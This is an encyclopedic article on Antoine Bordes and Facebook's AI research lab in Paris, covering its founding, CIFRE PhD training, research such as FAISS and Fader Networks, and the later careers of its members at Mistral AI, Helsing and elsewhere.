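# Antoine Bordes, Facebook's AI research lab in Paris, and the growth of French AI

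## How the Paris lab began and what Antoine Bordes did there

Antoine Bordes is a computer scientist who directed Facebook's artificial intelligence (AI) lab in Paris and later co-managed the company's AI research worldwide. The lab opened in June 2015 as part of FAIR, which Facebook founded in 2013 as Facebook AI Research and which is now called Fundamental AI Research. It was FAIR's first lab outside the United States. (Facebook became Meta in 2021.) More than 120 researchers and PhD students have worked at the Paris lab, according to Asterès' *Les trajectoires des chercheurs passés par META FAIR* (2025), a study of their later careers. Some later founded or joined other AI companies, including Mistral AI, a French developer of language models.

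FAIR was set up to do long-term research. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, and Mike Schroepfer, its chief technology officer, had concluded that AI was critical to the company's future, and they chose Yann LeCun to build a lab from scratch. LeCun, a French professor at New York University, specialised in deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. In The Next Web's interview *How Facebook’s Yann LeCun is charting a path to human-level artificial intelligence* (2020), he recalled having "somewhat of a carte blanche" in organising the lab. By June 2015 it had about 40 members, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Vanian's *Facebook to expand artificial intelligence team to Paris* (2015). They worked in New York and at Facebook's headquarters in Menlo Park, California.

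### Why Facebook chose Paris

Facebook announced the Paris lab on 2 June 2015. The new team would work on the same subjects as the American teams: image recognition, speech recognition, natural language processing (getting computers to handle human language) and the computing infrastructure behind them. Facebook said it hoped the research would eventually improve services such as News Feed, photos and search.

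Reports from 2015 suggest that the lab started with five or six people and aimed for between 12 and about 15. AFP's *Facebook opens new artificial intelligence lab in Paris* (2015) counted six researchers and reported that the company would more than double that number by the end of the year. Tobin's *Facebook opens AI research lab in Paris, first outside US* (2015) relayed a BBC report that the team would grow from six researchers to 12. Gènéthique's *Artificial intelligence* (2015), citing the French broadcaster BFM, reported that the team had five people and that LeCun intended to hire "ten or so" more.

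The Paris lab kept growing after that. In September 2017 FAIR had about 105 researchers and software engineers, and LeCun told Vanian (2017) that they were spread "more or less equally" over Menlo Park, New York and Paris, which would put roughly 35 in Paris. Four months later Facebook announced that it would double the number of scientists at the Paris lab to 60, which implies about 30 at the time. The estimate of 35 includes engineers, so the two figures are compatible.

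Facebook said publicly that it chose Paris for its talent. In its announcement, the company described France as home to some of the best researchers in the world, and Schroepfer told AFP that the city had a concentration of talent in computing and AI. According to Gènéthique, Facebook also considered the research tax credit, through which the French state refunds part of what companies spend on research.

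In the 2020 interview, LeCun said that FAIR had first planned to put its European lab in London, where DeepMind, the AI company that Google had bought in 2014, was already a large presence. Facebook turned to Paris after studying the availability of researchers. London was "a more difficult turf to enter", he said, whereas continental Europe was "completely open", with essentially no ambitious lab for fundamental AI research. AFP had already reported in June 2015 that Facebook initially considered Britain.

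The two explanations are compatible. A city with many trained researchers and few companies offering them jobs in basic research is a good place to recruit. But LeCun's description plays down the public institutes, which did a great deal of basic research and had trained or employed many of the people Facebook wanted. LeCun also had a stake in the choice. Smith (2025), in *AI whiz Yann LeCun is already targeting a $3.5 billion valuation*, credits LeCun with convincing the company to open in Paris.

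Inria, France's national institute for computer science research, was a partner from the lab's first day. Facebook had signed a collaboration agreement with Inria that opened joint study opportunities to PhD students, postdoctoral researchers and other research staff.

### Florent Perronnin and the succession

The lab's first head was Florent Perronnin, although Bordes is the director named most often in coverage of it. Perronnin, an engineer with a doctorate from EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, had spent ten years at Xerox's European research centre and a Panasonic laboratory for language research. Passebon (2016), in *Ces Français ont un incroyable talent*, first published in October 2015, names Perronnin as the head, as does Gènéthique's report from the week of the opening. XPRIZE's *Florent Perronnin*, a later biography, describes him as "founding Director" of the Paris team.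 Passebon also mentions an early recruit, Camille Couprie, who came from the energy research institute IFP Énergies nouvelles and had earlier been a postdoctoral researcher with LeCun in New York.

Bordes had joined Facebook in 2014, but not, it seems, in France. *Large-scale Simple Question Answering with Memory Networks* (Bordes, Usunier and colleagues, 2015), which dates from June 2015, the month the Paris lab opened, lists his address as Facebook's office at 770 Broadway, New York, and Nicolas Usunier's as avenue de Wagram in Paris. The addresses are decent evidence of which team each researcher belonged to, so Bordes was probably in the New York team when Perronnin was starting the French one. Conference biographies of Bordes agree that he joined in 2014 but don't name an office, so where he worked in that first year remains uncertain.

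No public source gives the date Bordes took over in Paris. He had the job by 22 January 2018, when *Facebook Is Making Big Investments in Europe in a Continent-Wide Charm Offensive* (Meyer, 2018) quoted him as the lab's director on the plan to expand it. Business Insider also called him director in its report on the plan.

Perronnin's movements narrow the period a little. In October 2016 the research centre near Grenoble now known as Naver Labs Europe listed a tutorial by Perronnin among its own researchers' contributions to a computer vision conference in Amsterdam. In July 2017 Perronnin gave a presentation for Naver Labs Europe at another conference. The 2016 listing suggests that Perronnin had already left Facebook. Even if so, that doesn't show when Bordes was appointed, because somebody else may have run the lab in between. It is safest to say that Bordes became director between the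 end of 2015 and January 2018.

### Bordes' career before and after the lab

Bordes received a PhD in machine learning from Pierre and Marie Curie University in Paris, now part of Sorbonne University, in early 2010. The French armament agency, which buys equipment for the armed forces, gave him a grant for the doctorate in 2006 and a thesis prize in 2012, according to ActuIA's *Antoine Bordes*. The French Association for Artificial Intelligence also gave the thesis a prize in 2011. From 2004 to 2009, Bordes collaborated regularly with the machine learning department of NEC Labs in Princeton, according to VideoLectures' *Antoine Bordes*.

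In 2010 Bordes went to the University of Montreal as a postdoctoral fellow in the lab of Yoshua Bengio, who later shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton. He then took a permanent research post in France, which Applied Machine Learning Days' *Antoine Bordes* places at CNRS, France's largest public research organisation, in the Heudiasyc laboratory of the University of Technology of Compiègne, north of Paris. In 2013 CNRS awarded him a scholarship for scientific excellence, and Google gave him a research award for university staff. A year later he left for Facebook. Such moves from French public research to American companies later became a subject of debate in France.

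The directorship in Paris led to a wider role. AI-Pulse's *Antoine Bordes*, a 2025 conference biography, describes nine years at FAIR, the last three as co-managing director, which puts the start of that post at about 2020. Calcalist's *Companies Must Invest in Research Unrelated to Their Product, Says Facebook Exec* (2019) calls Bordes Facebook's director of AI research, with no mention of Paris in the job title. But journalists shorten job titles, so the article is weak evidence of an earlier promotion.

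On 15 March 2023 Helsing (2023), a European defence company founded two years earlier, announced that Bordes was joining as vice president for AI to lead its AI researchers and engineers. It described him as Meta's most senior AI expert in Europe and as global co-managing director of FAIR. Bordes said the war in Ukraine was part of his reason for moving. The AI-Pulse biography still lists him as vice president in 2025, while The Org's *Antoine Bordes*, an undated staff directory entry, also lists him as chief scientist.

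### What Bordes decided as director

The director of a company's research lab normally decides whom to hire, which topics to staff, how many PhD students the lab can supervise and which universities or institutes it works with, within a budget set by the parent company. At FAIR Paris, several of the most important choices were made before Bordes took over or by people above him. LeCun set the publishing policy and announced the first hiring target. The agreement with Inria was already in place when the lab opened under Perronnin.

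XPRIZE says in its biography of Bordes that he managed the Paris lab, and AI-Pulse credits him with "building out" FAIR. In the Helsing announcement, Bordes himself speaks of building up Meta's AI research team. Short biographies and press releases like these tend to present people favourably, and none of them names a researcher Bordes hired or a research programme he started.

Bordes was Facebook's spokesman for the 2018 expansion, which included more PhD places. Meyer attributes the decision to expand to Facebook. As director of the lab, Bordes probably had some say in a plan to double its scientific staff, but how much is unknown. There is even less evidence about his role in partnerships. ActuIA's page on him links to an article about Cap'FALC, a project of Inria, FAIR and Unapei, a French federation of associations for people with intellectual disabilities. The link associates him with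 the project but doesn't show whether he arranged it.

### Bordes' own research

Bordes's papers are much better documented. He worked on getting computers to answer questions in ordinary language, using large databases in which each fact has the form subject, relationship, object. *Open Question Answering with Weakly Supervised Embedding Models* (2014) describes a system that turns questions and stored facts into vectors (lists of numbers) and is trained to give a question and the fact that answers it similar vectors. "What do Jamaican people speak?" should then have a vector close to that of the fact linking Jamaica to its languages. For the 2015 paper, Bordes and colleagues had people write 108,442 such questions, each paired with the fact that answers it. The largest earlier benchmark had fewer than 6,000. By 2017 and 2018, Bordes was co-writing papers on answering questions from the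 text of Wikipedia and on systems that hold a conversation, according to the publication index dblp. Language was one of the subjects Facebook had named for Paris in 2015, although much of this work involved colleagues in New York.

### Open research and the example of FAISS

FAIR published nearly all of its work and released most of its code for anyone to use. Facebook called this an "open model" in the Paris announcement, and LeCun gave The Next Web practical reasons for it. Scientists build their reputation on published work, so a lab that forbids publication cannot hire the best of them. LeCun was not worried that rivals would copy the results, because much of a technique's value came from Facebook's ability to put it into its own services. Facebook also lacked the science for many of the products it wanted, and expected to develop it faster if researchers elsewhere worked on the same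 problems.

One good example from the Paris lab is FAISS (Facebook AI Similarity Search), a software library for finding similar items in very large collections. A neural network first turns each photo, video or text into a vector, so that similar items have vectors close together. To find the images most like a given one, a program looks for the nearest vectors. Measuring the distance from the query to every stored vector gives an exact answer, but it is too slow for large collections. Memory is also a problem, since a billion vectors of 128 numbers each, at four bytes per number, take up 512 gigabytes.

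*The Faiss Library* (Douze, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) describes the two main ways FAISS gets around this. One is to compress each vector into a short code, which saves memory but makes the distances approximate. The other is to group the vectors beforehand and search only the few groups nearest to the query. Searching more groups takes longer but misses fewer of the true nearest neighbours. The library has about a dozen index types that combine such methods, and users choose one based on the speed, memory and accuracy they need.

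The first paper, *Billion-scale similarity search with GPUs* (Johnson, Douze and Jégou, 2017), showed how to run these searches on graphics processors, the chips that also train neural networks. Their program was 8.5 times faster than the best earlier one for such chips. Using four of these chips, it linked each of a billion vectors to its near neighbours in under 12 hours. Matthijs Douze and Hervé Jégou worked in Paris and Jeff Johnson in New York, so The Next Web simplifies a little when it counts FAISS among the Paris lab's inventions. Bordes is not an author, and it is unclear whether he was already director in February 2017, the paper's date.

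Facebook released the code in 2017. The company could use the library to recommend Instagram posts or to find extremist videos that had been slightly altered and reposted. Outside use grew quickly. In 2018 Facebook reported that the library had more than 5,000 stars, which are roughly users' bookmarks, on the code-sharing site GitHub. Douze and colleagues later counted 37,000 stars and six million downloads. Both are loose measures, since one user can account for many downloads, and commercial adoption is firmer evidence. Zilliz, which sells databases for searching vectors, uses FAISS as one of its core engines, and its competitor Pinecone started out with FAISS before writing its own. One of Douze's co-authors on the later paper works at Zilliz, and another lists the Chinese AI company DeepSeek as an affiliation.

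## How the lab trained PhD students with French institutions

Asterès counted 123 researchers, engineers and students at FAIR Paris since its opening, 64 of whom came to do a PhD. They did so under CIFRE, a scheme France created in 1981. The company employs the student, a public research lab co-supervises the work, and the state pays part of the cost. The national association for research and technology (ANRT) runs the scheme for the research ministry.

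A company cannot award a doctorate, so Facebook needed public partners, and Inria was the first. On the day the lab opened, Dominique Nora (2015) wrote in L'Observateur that Facebook was still trying to set up the partnership, which suggests that the agreement Facebook announced was only a framework. François Sillion, Inria's deputy head for science, told Nora that the institute's scientists should not stay in an ivory tower. Inria already had a similar partnership with Microsoft. Nora also listed the École normale supérieure and Pierre and Marie Curie University among Paris's attractions, and researchers with posts at both soon co-authored the lab's papers.

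### The steps of a CIFRE PhD

The current rules come from a decree of December 2025, so FAIR Paris's earlier students worked under older versions. Sorbonne Paris Nord University's guide, *Lettre de cadrage du dispositif CIFRE/COFRA*, describes the procedure. The company and the public lab first write a research plan together and find a candidate with a master's degree. The university's doctoral school examines the plan and the candidate. Meanwhile, the public lab works out its costs and negotiates with the company over money and who owns the results.

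The company then applies to ANRT, which decides within about two to three months. If ANRT approves, the company hires the student on a permanent or 36-month fixed-term contract, and the student enrols at the university like any other doctoral student. The company and the university also sign a collaboration contract. Since the 2026 reform, they must sign it before the thesis begins, according to Université de Lille's *Réforme des CIFRE 2026*.

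For applications filed in 2026, the company must pay the student at least €27,600 a year gross. Through ANRT, the state gives the company €14,000 a year for three years. That subsidy has stayed the same since 2013, while the minimum salary has risen.

The company can also claim the research tax credit on the costs it bears itself. les-aides.fr's *CIFRE*, a guide to business subsidies, lists a credit of €10,595 or more and an older minimum salary of €23,484. If the credit is annual, as it seems to be, the state contributed at least €24,595 a year in total, slightly more than the lowest gross salary a company could pay. The company still had to pay for social contributions, equipment and its own supervisors' time.

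FAIR Paris used the fixed-term version. Facebook's recruitment page *FAIR Paris*, from about 2020, offers PhD students a three-year CIFRE contract "to work in collaboration with a public research lab". According to a later Meta job advert, *PhD Student, AI*, students enrol with a partner such as Sorbonne University, Inria, CNRS or PSL, a Paris university that includes the École normale supérieure. Academics at the partner lab and research scientists at FAIR supervise them jointly.

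Who owns the results depends on the contract. At Sorbonne Paris Nord, the university and the company normally own joint results together. If the company uses them commercially, it owes the university a fair financial return, and it can negotiate exclusive rights in a particular field. The university must remain free to publish. FAIR's terms went further on openness, since Meta expects the work on both sides to be "open science and open source", according to the advert. The advert doesn't mention patents or code ownership.

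At the end the student defends the thesis, the university awards the doctorate and the fixed-term contract runs out. Neither the company nor the graduate has a duty to continue the employment. Of the 42 FAIR Paris students who had finished by the end of 2024, 16 were still at Meta when Asterès looked them up.

### Guillaume Lample and "Fader Networks"

One of these students was Guillaume Lample, who later co-founded Mistral AI. According to ActuIA's *Guillaume Lample*, he took a master's in mathematics at the École polytechnique, studied at Carnegie Mellon University, and then began a CIFRE thesis shared between Facebook and Pierre and Marie Curie University. *Fader Networks* (Lample, Zeghidour and colleagues, 2017) lists him at both Facebook AI Research and LIP6, the university's computer science lab. *Phrase-Based & Neural Unsupervised Machine Translation* (Lample, Ott and colleagues, 2018)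 lists him at Facebook and the Sorbonne. He was therefore probably working on the thesis from June 2017 or earlier until at least April 2018.

Ludovic Denoyer of LIP6 is the most likely academic supervisor, because he co-wrote both papers and is the only co-author besides Lample with a Sorbonne affiliation. Among the Facebook researchers, Marc'Aurelio Ranzato also co-wrote both papers, while Bordes and Nicolas Usunier co-wrote only the first. Bordes did research with Lample, but there is less reason to think he supervised the thesis.

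"Fader Networks" presents a system for changing one feature of a photograph, such as whether a person is wearing glasses, while leaving the rest alone. This is hard because the training photographs don't come in pairs showing the same face with and without glasses. An encoder compresses the photograph into a set of numbers, and a decoder rebuilds the photograph from those numbers and a list of features ("glasses: yes"). Trained only to rebuild photographs, the decoder learns to ignore the list, because the numbers already contain the information about the glasses.

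Lample and colleagues therefore added a third network, which predicts the features from the encoder's numbers. They trained the encoder to make those predictions fail while still allowing a good reconstruction. Once information about glasses is filtered out of the numbers, the decoder has to get it from the list, so a user can add or remove glasses by changing the list. The user can also adjust a feature gradually, like a fader on a sound mixing desk.

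The method was a clear advance on an earlier one for mouths and glasses, but a small one for smiles. People who judged the altered pictures took 79% of those with a changed mouth for real photographs, against 11% for the earlier method. The figures were 45% and 10% for glasses, and 31% and 23% for smiles. Lample and colleagues presented the work at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in December 2017, and Facebook released the code.

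Other students or young researchers had similar double affiliations. Neil Zeghidour, the second author of "Fader Networks", worked at Facebook and at a cognitive science lab of the École normale supérieure. Alexis Conneau, a co-author of the translation paper, was at Facebook and the University of Le Mans, so the lab also had a partner outside Paris. The translation paper was about learning to translate from large collections of text in each language, without the matched translations such systems usually need.

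### The January 2018 pledge

On 22 January 2018, Facebook announced that it would double the lab's researchers from 30 to 60 and expand its PhD programme. That day, President Emmanuel Macron received the heads of 140 multinational companies at Versailles, at a summit meant to attract investment. Le Quotidien du Médecin, a newspaper for doctors, reported that Facebook would spend €10 million more by 2022 and quadruple the number of PhD students. It would also give ten servers to research institutes, create a fund for collecting open data and strengthen its partnership with Inria.

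Meyer reported that the €10 million would pay for the extra PhD places and for servers and data for public institutions, which suggests that it did not include the salaries of the 30 new researchers. Accounts differ on the size of the increase. Le Quotidien du Médecin called it a tripling of the money already committed, which implies about €5 million before. *Choose France*, published by Campus France, the state agency that promotes French higher education abroad, described the new money as three times the existing budget, which implies about €3.3 million before.

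Some reports gave higher staff numbers. BloombergQuint's *Google, Facebook Target Paris as a Center for AI Expansion* reported that the team would double to 100 people by 2022, and Kaufman (2018), in *Facebook, Google Pledge to Expand AI Investments in France*, gave its existing size as 50. These figures probably include PhD students. Sixty researchers and 40 students make 100. At the start, 30 researchers and 10 to 15 students make 40 to 45, and a few engineers or some rounding would account for the rest.

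The starting number of students is uncertain. Meyer reported an increase from 10 to 40, but in July 2018 Facebook wrote that it had raised the number in the CIFRE programme from 15 to 40, which is well short of quadrupling.

### What came of the pledge

Facebook kept its promise on servers quickly, reporting in the same July 2018 post that it had funded ten for French public institutions. The Ministère de l'Enseignement supérieur et de la Recherche's *Stratégie nationale de recherche en IA* (2018) describes two further gifts from Facebook, which the government announced in November: $2 million for a competition to build data sets on sustainable development topics such as land use and water shortages, and $3 million for more computing power for AI research. The $2 million looks like the open data money promised in January, but it is unclear whether either gift came out of the €10 million.

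The lab seems to have missed its target of 40 PhD students for 2022. Asterès found 22 PhDs under way in data published in April 2025, although a chart in the same study shows 24. The lab could have shrunk after 2022, but it had enrolled only 64 students in about ten years. For 40 of them to have been there at once, nearly two-thirds of all its students would have had to overlap, on three-year contracts. If Facebook meant 40 students in total over the five years of the plan, it may well have reached the target, but its wording, "from 15 students to 40", fits a count at one time better.

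Facebook also seems to have missed its target of having 60 researchers at the lab by 2022. Asterès counted only 59 researchers and engineers who had ever joined, including those who had since left. The study relied on LinkedIn and similar profiles, so it could have missed people, particularly those who left early, but it would have to have missed many for the lab to have had 60 researchers at once.

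Asterès also wrote that "around ten" students complete a PhD each year, which is inconsistent with its own numbers. With three-year contracts, the lab's first students would have finished in about 2018. Ten a year from 2018 to 2024 would give 70 doctorates, but Asterès counted 42, or six a year. The 22 current students would finish at about seven a year.

### The Villani report and the national strategy

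When Facebook made its pledge, the French government was preparing a national AI policy. In September 2017 the prime minister, Édouard Philippe, had asked Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament, to advise on one. Villani finished in March 2018, and Macron presented the strategy on 29 March, two months after the Versailles summit.

Villani (2018) was wary of large American technology companies. He wrote that European firms, convinced they had already lost the race, often gave in to the giants of the field, sometimes at the expense of promising French start-ups. But he recommended more shared work between universities and companies, and he wanted time spent in industry to count towards a researcher's career in the public sector. He also recommended better pay for public researchers, especially early in their careers.

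The government committed €1.5 billion of public money over the five-year presidential term. Facebook's €10 million was less than 1% of that. The strategy also relied on the kind of training that FAIR Paris offered. It aimed to raise the number of new AI doctoral students supported each year from 250 to 500. Under one part of the plan, the state would pay half the cost of a thesis, and either the host public lab or a company using CIFRE would pay the other half. Public researchers could spend 50% of their time on a private project, up from 20%.

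According to the same government document, French universities awarded 1,054 doctorates in AI over the four years to 2018, or more than 260 a year. FAIR Paris's six a year would be about 2% of that. With so few students, whatever influence the lab had on French AI came from who they were and what they did later.

### Facebook's part in PRAIRIE

The strategy also created a small network of AI institutes. The state provided up to €100 million of their €300 million total budget, and public bodies and companies provided the rest. One of the institutes was PRAIRIE, the Paris Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, founded by CNRS, Inria, the Institut Pasteur, PSL and the University of Paris. The state selected it in April 2019, and it officially opened on 2 October.

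Facebook was one of 16 company partners that PRAIRIE (2019) named at its opening, along with Google, Microsoft, Amazon and French industrial groups such as Valeo. The institute began with 36 research chairs and nine posts for young researchers. It planned to publish basic research freely, work on companies' problems and train more students. Facebook supported PRAIRIE, but the public bodies ran it. The announcement does not give any company's contribution in money or staff, and it does not connect Bordes personally with the institute.

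### Public money and public researchers

One objection to labs like FAIR Paris is that they benefit from the state twice, because they hire people whom public institutions trained and employed, and receive public money for doing so. Villani came close to this argument in his report when he warned about the technology giants and called for better public salaries, but he was criticizing the wider situation, not Facebook's lab.

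At €42,000 for each thesis, CIFRE subsidies for the 64 students would bring Facebook about €2.7 million if each completed three years. The research tax credit on their contracts might add around €2 million at the minimum rate that les-aides.fr gives. Facebook could also claim the credit for its permanent researchers, which would probably be worth much more, but the amount it received is not public. Nora listed France's "attractive tax system for research" among the reasons for choosing Paris. This is weak evidence that the credit decided the matter, because the phrase is Nora's own, in a machine translation of the article, and not a quotation from a Facebook executive.

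The loss of staff is harder to measure. Bordes had left a permanent post at CNRS for Facebook. Denoyer, the academic on Lample's papers, also became linked to the company. *Current Ph.D. students*, a list from the Marseille computer science lab LIS, names him under both Facebook and the Sorbonne as co-supervisor of a thesis defended in 2020. A university gains little independent supervision if the academic supervisor also works for the company, although the list doesn't show how Denoyer divided his time.

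In its July 2018 post, Facebook defended such dual appointments by arguing that they let researchers keep teaching and advising students, much as professors of medicine or law combine a university job with practice. The company also said it was giving "millions in funding" to the schools it had hired from, so that professors could spend less time raising money. The post covered labs in several countries, and Facebook did not specify how much went to France.

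Supporters can also argue that the lab gave researchers a reason to stay in France. Asterès found that 93% of its current and former members, excluding those with unfinished PhDs, were still based there. But Meta paid for the study, and nobody knows how many would have stayed without the lab. Of those who had left Meta, only three were working in French public research, which had helped to train them.

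The argument that the results were shared is stronger. Anyone could read "Fader Networks" and use its code, including the public labs whose students had helped write it. But Facebook could benefit more from such work because it had far more money and computing power to put it to use.

The state has since decided it wants more of this kind of cooperation. The Ministère de l'Enseignement supérieur et de la Recherche's *Amplifier la recherche partenariale public-privé* (July 2025) called CIFRE theses a success to build on and proposed that the state match, euro for euro, what companies spend on laboratories they share with public institutions.

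## Where the lab's people went, from Mistral AI to Helsing

### The Asterès count

In April 2025, Asterès published the fullest count of where the lab's members went. It looked up 123 people, 22 of whom had unfinished PhDs. Of the other 101, 66 still worked for Meta and 35 had left. PhD students left far more often than staff, which is unsurprising because a CIFRE contract ends with the thesis. Of the 42 who had finished a thesis, 26 were working elsewhere, compared with nine of the 59 people who had joined as researchers or engineers.

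Asterès is inconsistent about the number of leavers. The two groups add up to 35, which is also the number in a heading of the French version. The same heading in the English version has 31, and the text of both versions refers to 32. Asterès' percentages fit 31 people exactly, whereas no whole number of people out of 32 or 35 comes to the 52% it reports for AI start-ups. Converted back into people, the shares are:

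| Where they went | Share | People | Employers named |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI start-ups | 52% | 16 | Mistral AI (9), Helsing, WaveForms |
| Google, Apple and Microsoft | 26% | 8 | Google DeepMind in Paris (6), Apple, Microsoft |
| French public research | 10% | 3 | Various universities |
| Non-profit private research | 10% | 3 | Kyutai (3) |
| Industry | 3% | 1 | Stellantis |

Four people are missing from Asterès's chart of destinations. Asterès may have had no current employer on record for them. The French version labels the chart as covering France, which might also explain the gap, but that label may be wrong because the destinations include WaveForms, a Silicon Valley company.

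Mistral AI employed more than half of the former lab members who were at start-ups. About a quarter of all the leavers had moved to another large American company, mostly without leaving Paris, so staying in the city often didn't mean working for a French employer.

The 93% who stayed in France include the people still at Meta, who made up two-thirds of the total and mostly worked in Paris. Asterès wrongly applies the figure in its summary to people who had left the lab. Of those who had left, 10% were abroad, so about 90% had stayed in France. That is still a high share, and it better measures whether France kept the people the lab trained.

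Asterès says it worked independently of Meta, its funder, and the funding probably had little effect on such simple counts. The lack of a comparison group is a bigger weakness. A fair test would compare the lab's PhD graduates with people who finished AI doctorates at Inria in the same years without a company contract, and count how many in each group started companies or left France. Asterès accepts that it cannot show that time at the lab caused any start-up's success, but says the lab probably contributed.

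### LLaMA and the researchers who wrote it

The lab's best-known departures came from the team behind LLaMA, Meta's first large language model to be widely used outside the company. The paper *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, February 2023) presented four models with between 7 and 65 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts during training. Lample and Timothée Lacroix were among its 14 authors.

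The team started from a 2022 finding by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind that, with a fixed amount of computing power for training, a smaller model trained on more text can outperform a larger one trained on less. Hoffmann's group recommended training a model with 10 billion parameters on about 200 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), or 20 per parameter.

That recommendation doesn't include the cost of using the model after training. A company pays for computing every time somebody asks the model a question, and a small model costs less each time, so it can be worth training a small model for much longer than the DeepMind result suggests. Touvron and colleagues gave their smallest model a trillion tokens, about 150 per parameter, and found it was still improving.

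The 13-billion-parameter version beat OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, on most benchmarks and could run on a single graphics processor. The largest version was competitive with the best models from Google and DeepMind. It fell a few points behind them on a broad test of academic knowledge, possibly because the team had trained it on relatively few books and academic papers.

More than half the authors left Meta within months of the paper, according to Fortune (2025). By May 2025 only Hugo Touvron, Xavier Martinet and Faisal Azhar remained, according to TechRepublic's *Will Meta’s Retention Issues Put Its Llama AI in Jeopardy?*. Aurélien Rodriguez had joined Cohere, a rival developer of language models. Armand Joulin, a research director at FAIR, went to Apple.

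Asterès found that 85% of researchers stayed, even though 11 of the 14 authors left. The figures differ largely because Asterès classed people by the position in which they arrived. It notes in the French version that Mistral's two founders from FAIR came as PhD students and later became researchers, so they count as departing PhD graduates and are not included in the 85% figure.

Some of the 14 may also have worked outside Paris. The paper lists everyone's affiliation as "Meta AI", with no city. heise online's *FAIR* places Llama's origins in Paris, but it is weak evidence about individual authors because it wrongly describes the whole FAIR team as based there. People who have just written a famous paper also receive more job offers than most.

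Even so, 85% is probably too high. Perronnin and Bordes both joined as experienced researchers and later left. If Asterès counted them, only seven others who joined as researchers or engineers had left in ten years. Asterès checked its names with current staff, who are more likely to remember recent colleagues than somebody who left in 2016. The figure also includes people hired shortly before the count, who had had little time to leave. The 65% for everyone is less misleading because it includes PhD students who became researchers, but it has the same problems with early leavers and recent recruits.

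### Mistral AI

Lample and Lacroix founded Mistral AI in April 2023 with Arthur Mensch, a researcher at DeepMind. Mistral's first employee had also been a PhD student and then a researcher at FAIR Paris, and part of the founding team met there, according to Asterès.

Lample and Lacroix had just helped build a language model that could compete with the best in the world. Much of the method was public. Touvron and colleagues had published the mixture of training data (two-thirds of it from a filtered crawl of English web pages), the sizes of the networks and the main training settings. But people who do the work also learn what fails, which papers mostly leave out. Training the largest model took 2,048 graphics processors about three weeks, or roughly a million processor-hours. In early 2023, few researchers in Europe had probably trained a model on that scale.

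Mistral's first model, released in September 2023, suggests that the founders kept to the same approach. It had about 7 billion parameters, like the smallest LLaMA, and anyone could download it. But other developers were also making small models by then, partly because LLaMA had shown how good they could be.

Mistral grew quickly. Fortune (2025) reported its value as $6 billion in April 2025. On 8 September 2026, the company announced that it had raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, including the new money (Euronews, *French start-up Mistral AI raises €3 billion in Samsung-led round*, 2026). Mistral calls this the largest sale of shares to investors by any European technology company in *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*. It says it operates in 20 countries and has more than 125 large corporate customers, including Airbus, HSBC and the Dutch chip-equipment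 maker ASML.

Mistral still releases open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. It now also sells computing capacity and finished products, and presents itself as a way for companies and governments to use AI without depending on a foreign supplier. FAIR never had to earn money this way, so the founders' time there explains their technical skill better than it explains Mistral's commercial success.

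### Kyutai, Nabla, WaveForms and AMI Labs

Kyutai, a non-profit lab in Paris, is the venture closest in spirit to FAIR because it does open research. Three of its six co-founders came from FAIR Paris, according to Asterès. In December 2025 some of Kyutai's researchers launched a company, Gradium, to sell voice technology. Its chief executive, Neil Zeghidour, was second author on "Fader Networks".

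Nabla, founded in 2018, makes software that reduces doctors' paperwork. Asterès traces the company to a former manager of research engineers at FAIR Paris but doesn't name the person. This is probably Alexandre LeBrun, who worked at FAIR before co-founding Nabla.

WaveForms, a Silicon Valley company, worked on AI-generated speech. One of its two founders was Alexis Conneau, Lample's co-author on the translation paper, who had been a PhD student at FAIR Paris and then worked at OpenAI. Meta bought WaveForms in August 2025, four months after Asterès counted it among the places that benefited from people leaving Meta.

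LeCun started his own company, AMI Labs, after leaving Meta at the end of 2025. It is developing "world models", systems that use video and other data about physical surroundings to learn how things behave and what an action will lead to. LeCun argues that language models alone cannot reach human-level intelligence because they only predict text. Fortune (2025) listed robotics, transport and health care as possible uses, and reported that LeCun considers Paris the right place for the work.

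LeCun had led FAIR from New York, so AMI's connection with the Paris lab depends partly on its other staff. Its chief executive, LeBrun, came from Nabla. AMI's research also began inside Meta. According to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, FAIR already called its world-model project AMI, and Joëlle Pineau led it until she left in 2025. AMI Labs therefore took over a research programme as well as people, but Pineau's role means the programme came from FAIR as a whole, not just from Paris.

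### Helsing and its partnership with Mistral

Asterès also lists Helsing, the defence company that Bordes joined in 2023, as a destination. It doesn't say who went there or how many, but Bordes is presumably one of them. He had been a manager at FAIR, whereas Lample and Lacroix left research jobs to start a company.

In February 2025, during an international AI summit in Paris, Helsing and Mistral announced that they would jointly develop AI models for defence. The models would combine images, language and actions, so that a military system could interpret its surroundings and communicate with its operator. Former FAIR Paris researchers held senior posts at both companies, and Bordes and Lample had co-written "Fader Networks". These ties may have made the partnership easier to arrange, but there is no public evidence that they did. The companies also had a commercial reason to cooperate,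 since Mistral built language models and Helsing sold to armed forces.

### What happened to FAIR Paris

For a time, Meta protected its Paris researchers from job cuts. In January 2024 it planned to eliminate 94 of its 358 jobs in France but spare the AI research teams in Paris, according to Eurofound, the European Union agency that tracks company restructuring.

FAIR's position within Meta then weakened. In June 2025 Zuckerberg created Meta Superintelligence Labs and placed FAIR in it beside the teams that build Meta's products and main models, according to an internal memo reported by Fortune (2025). In October the company cut about 600 AI jobs. The cuts affected FAIR, while Meta kept hiring for its superintelligence lab, according to Euronews (2025). Meta did not say how many of the lost jobs were in Paris.

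A larger reduction in France followed in 2026. Meta's French subsidiary was completing a plan for about 100 of its 300 employees to leave, according to La Lettre's *Meta France lance un plan de départs* (2026). The departures are voluntary, according to Ficca's *Meta supprime un tiers de ses effectifs en France* (2026), and 100 is the maximum. It is unclear how many of the 100, if any, work at FAIR Paris. Asterès found that two-thirds of the lab's people were still at Meta, but that was before all of these changes, and the share is probably lower now.

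People who left gave several reasons, but the main one for the LLaMA team seems to have been a dispute over computing power. Fortune, citing The Information, reported that many left after competing for it with another Meta team, whose rival model the company later abandoned. Fortune includes Mistral's two founders from FAIR in this group but doesn't quote either on the dispute. They may equally have left because they saw a chance to build a company.

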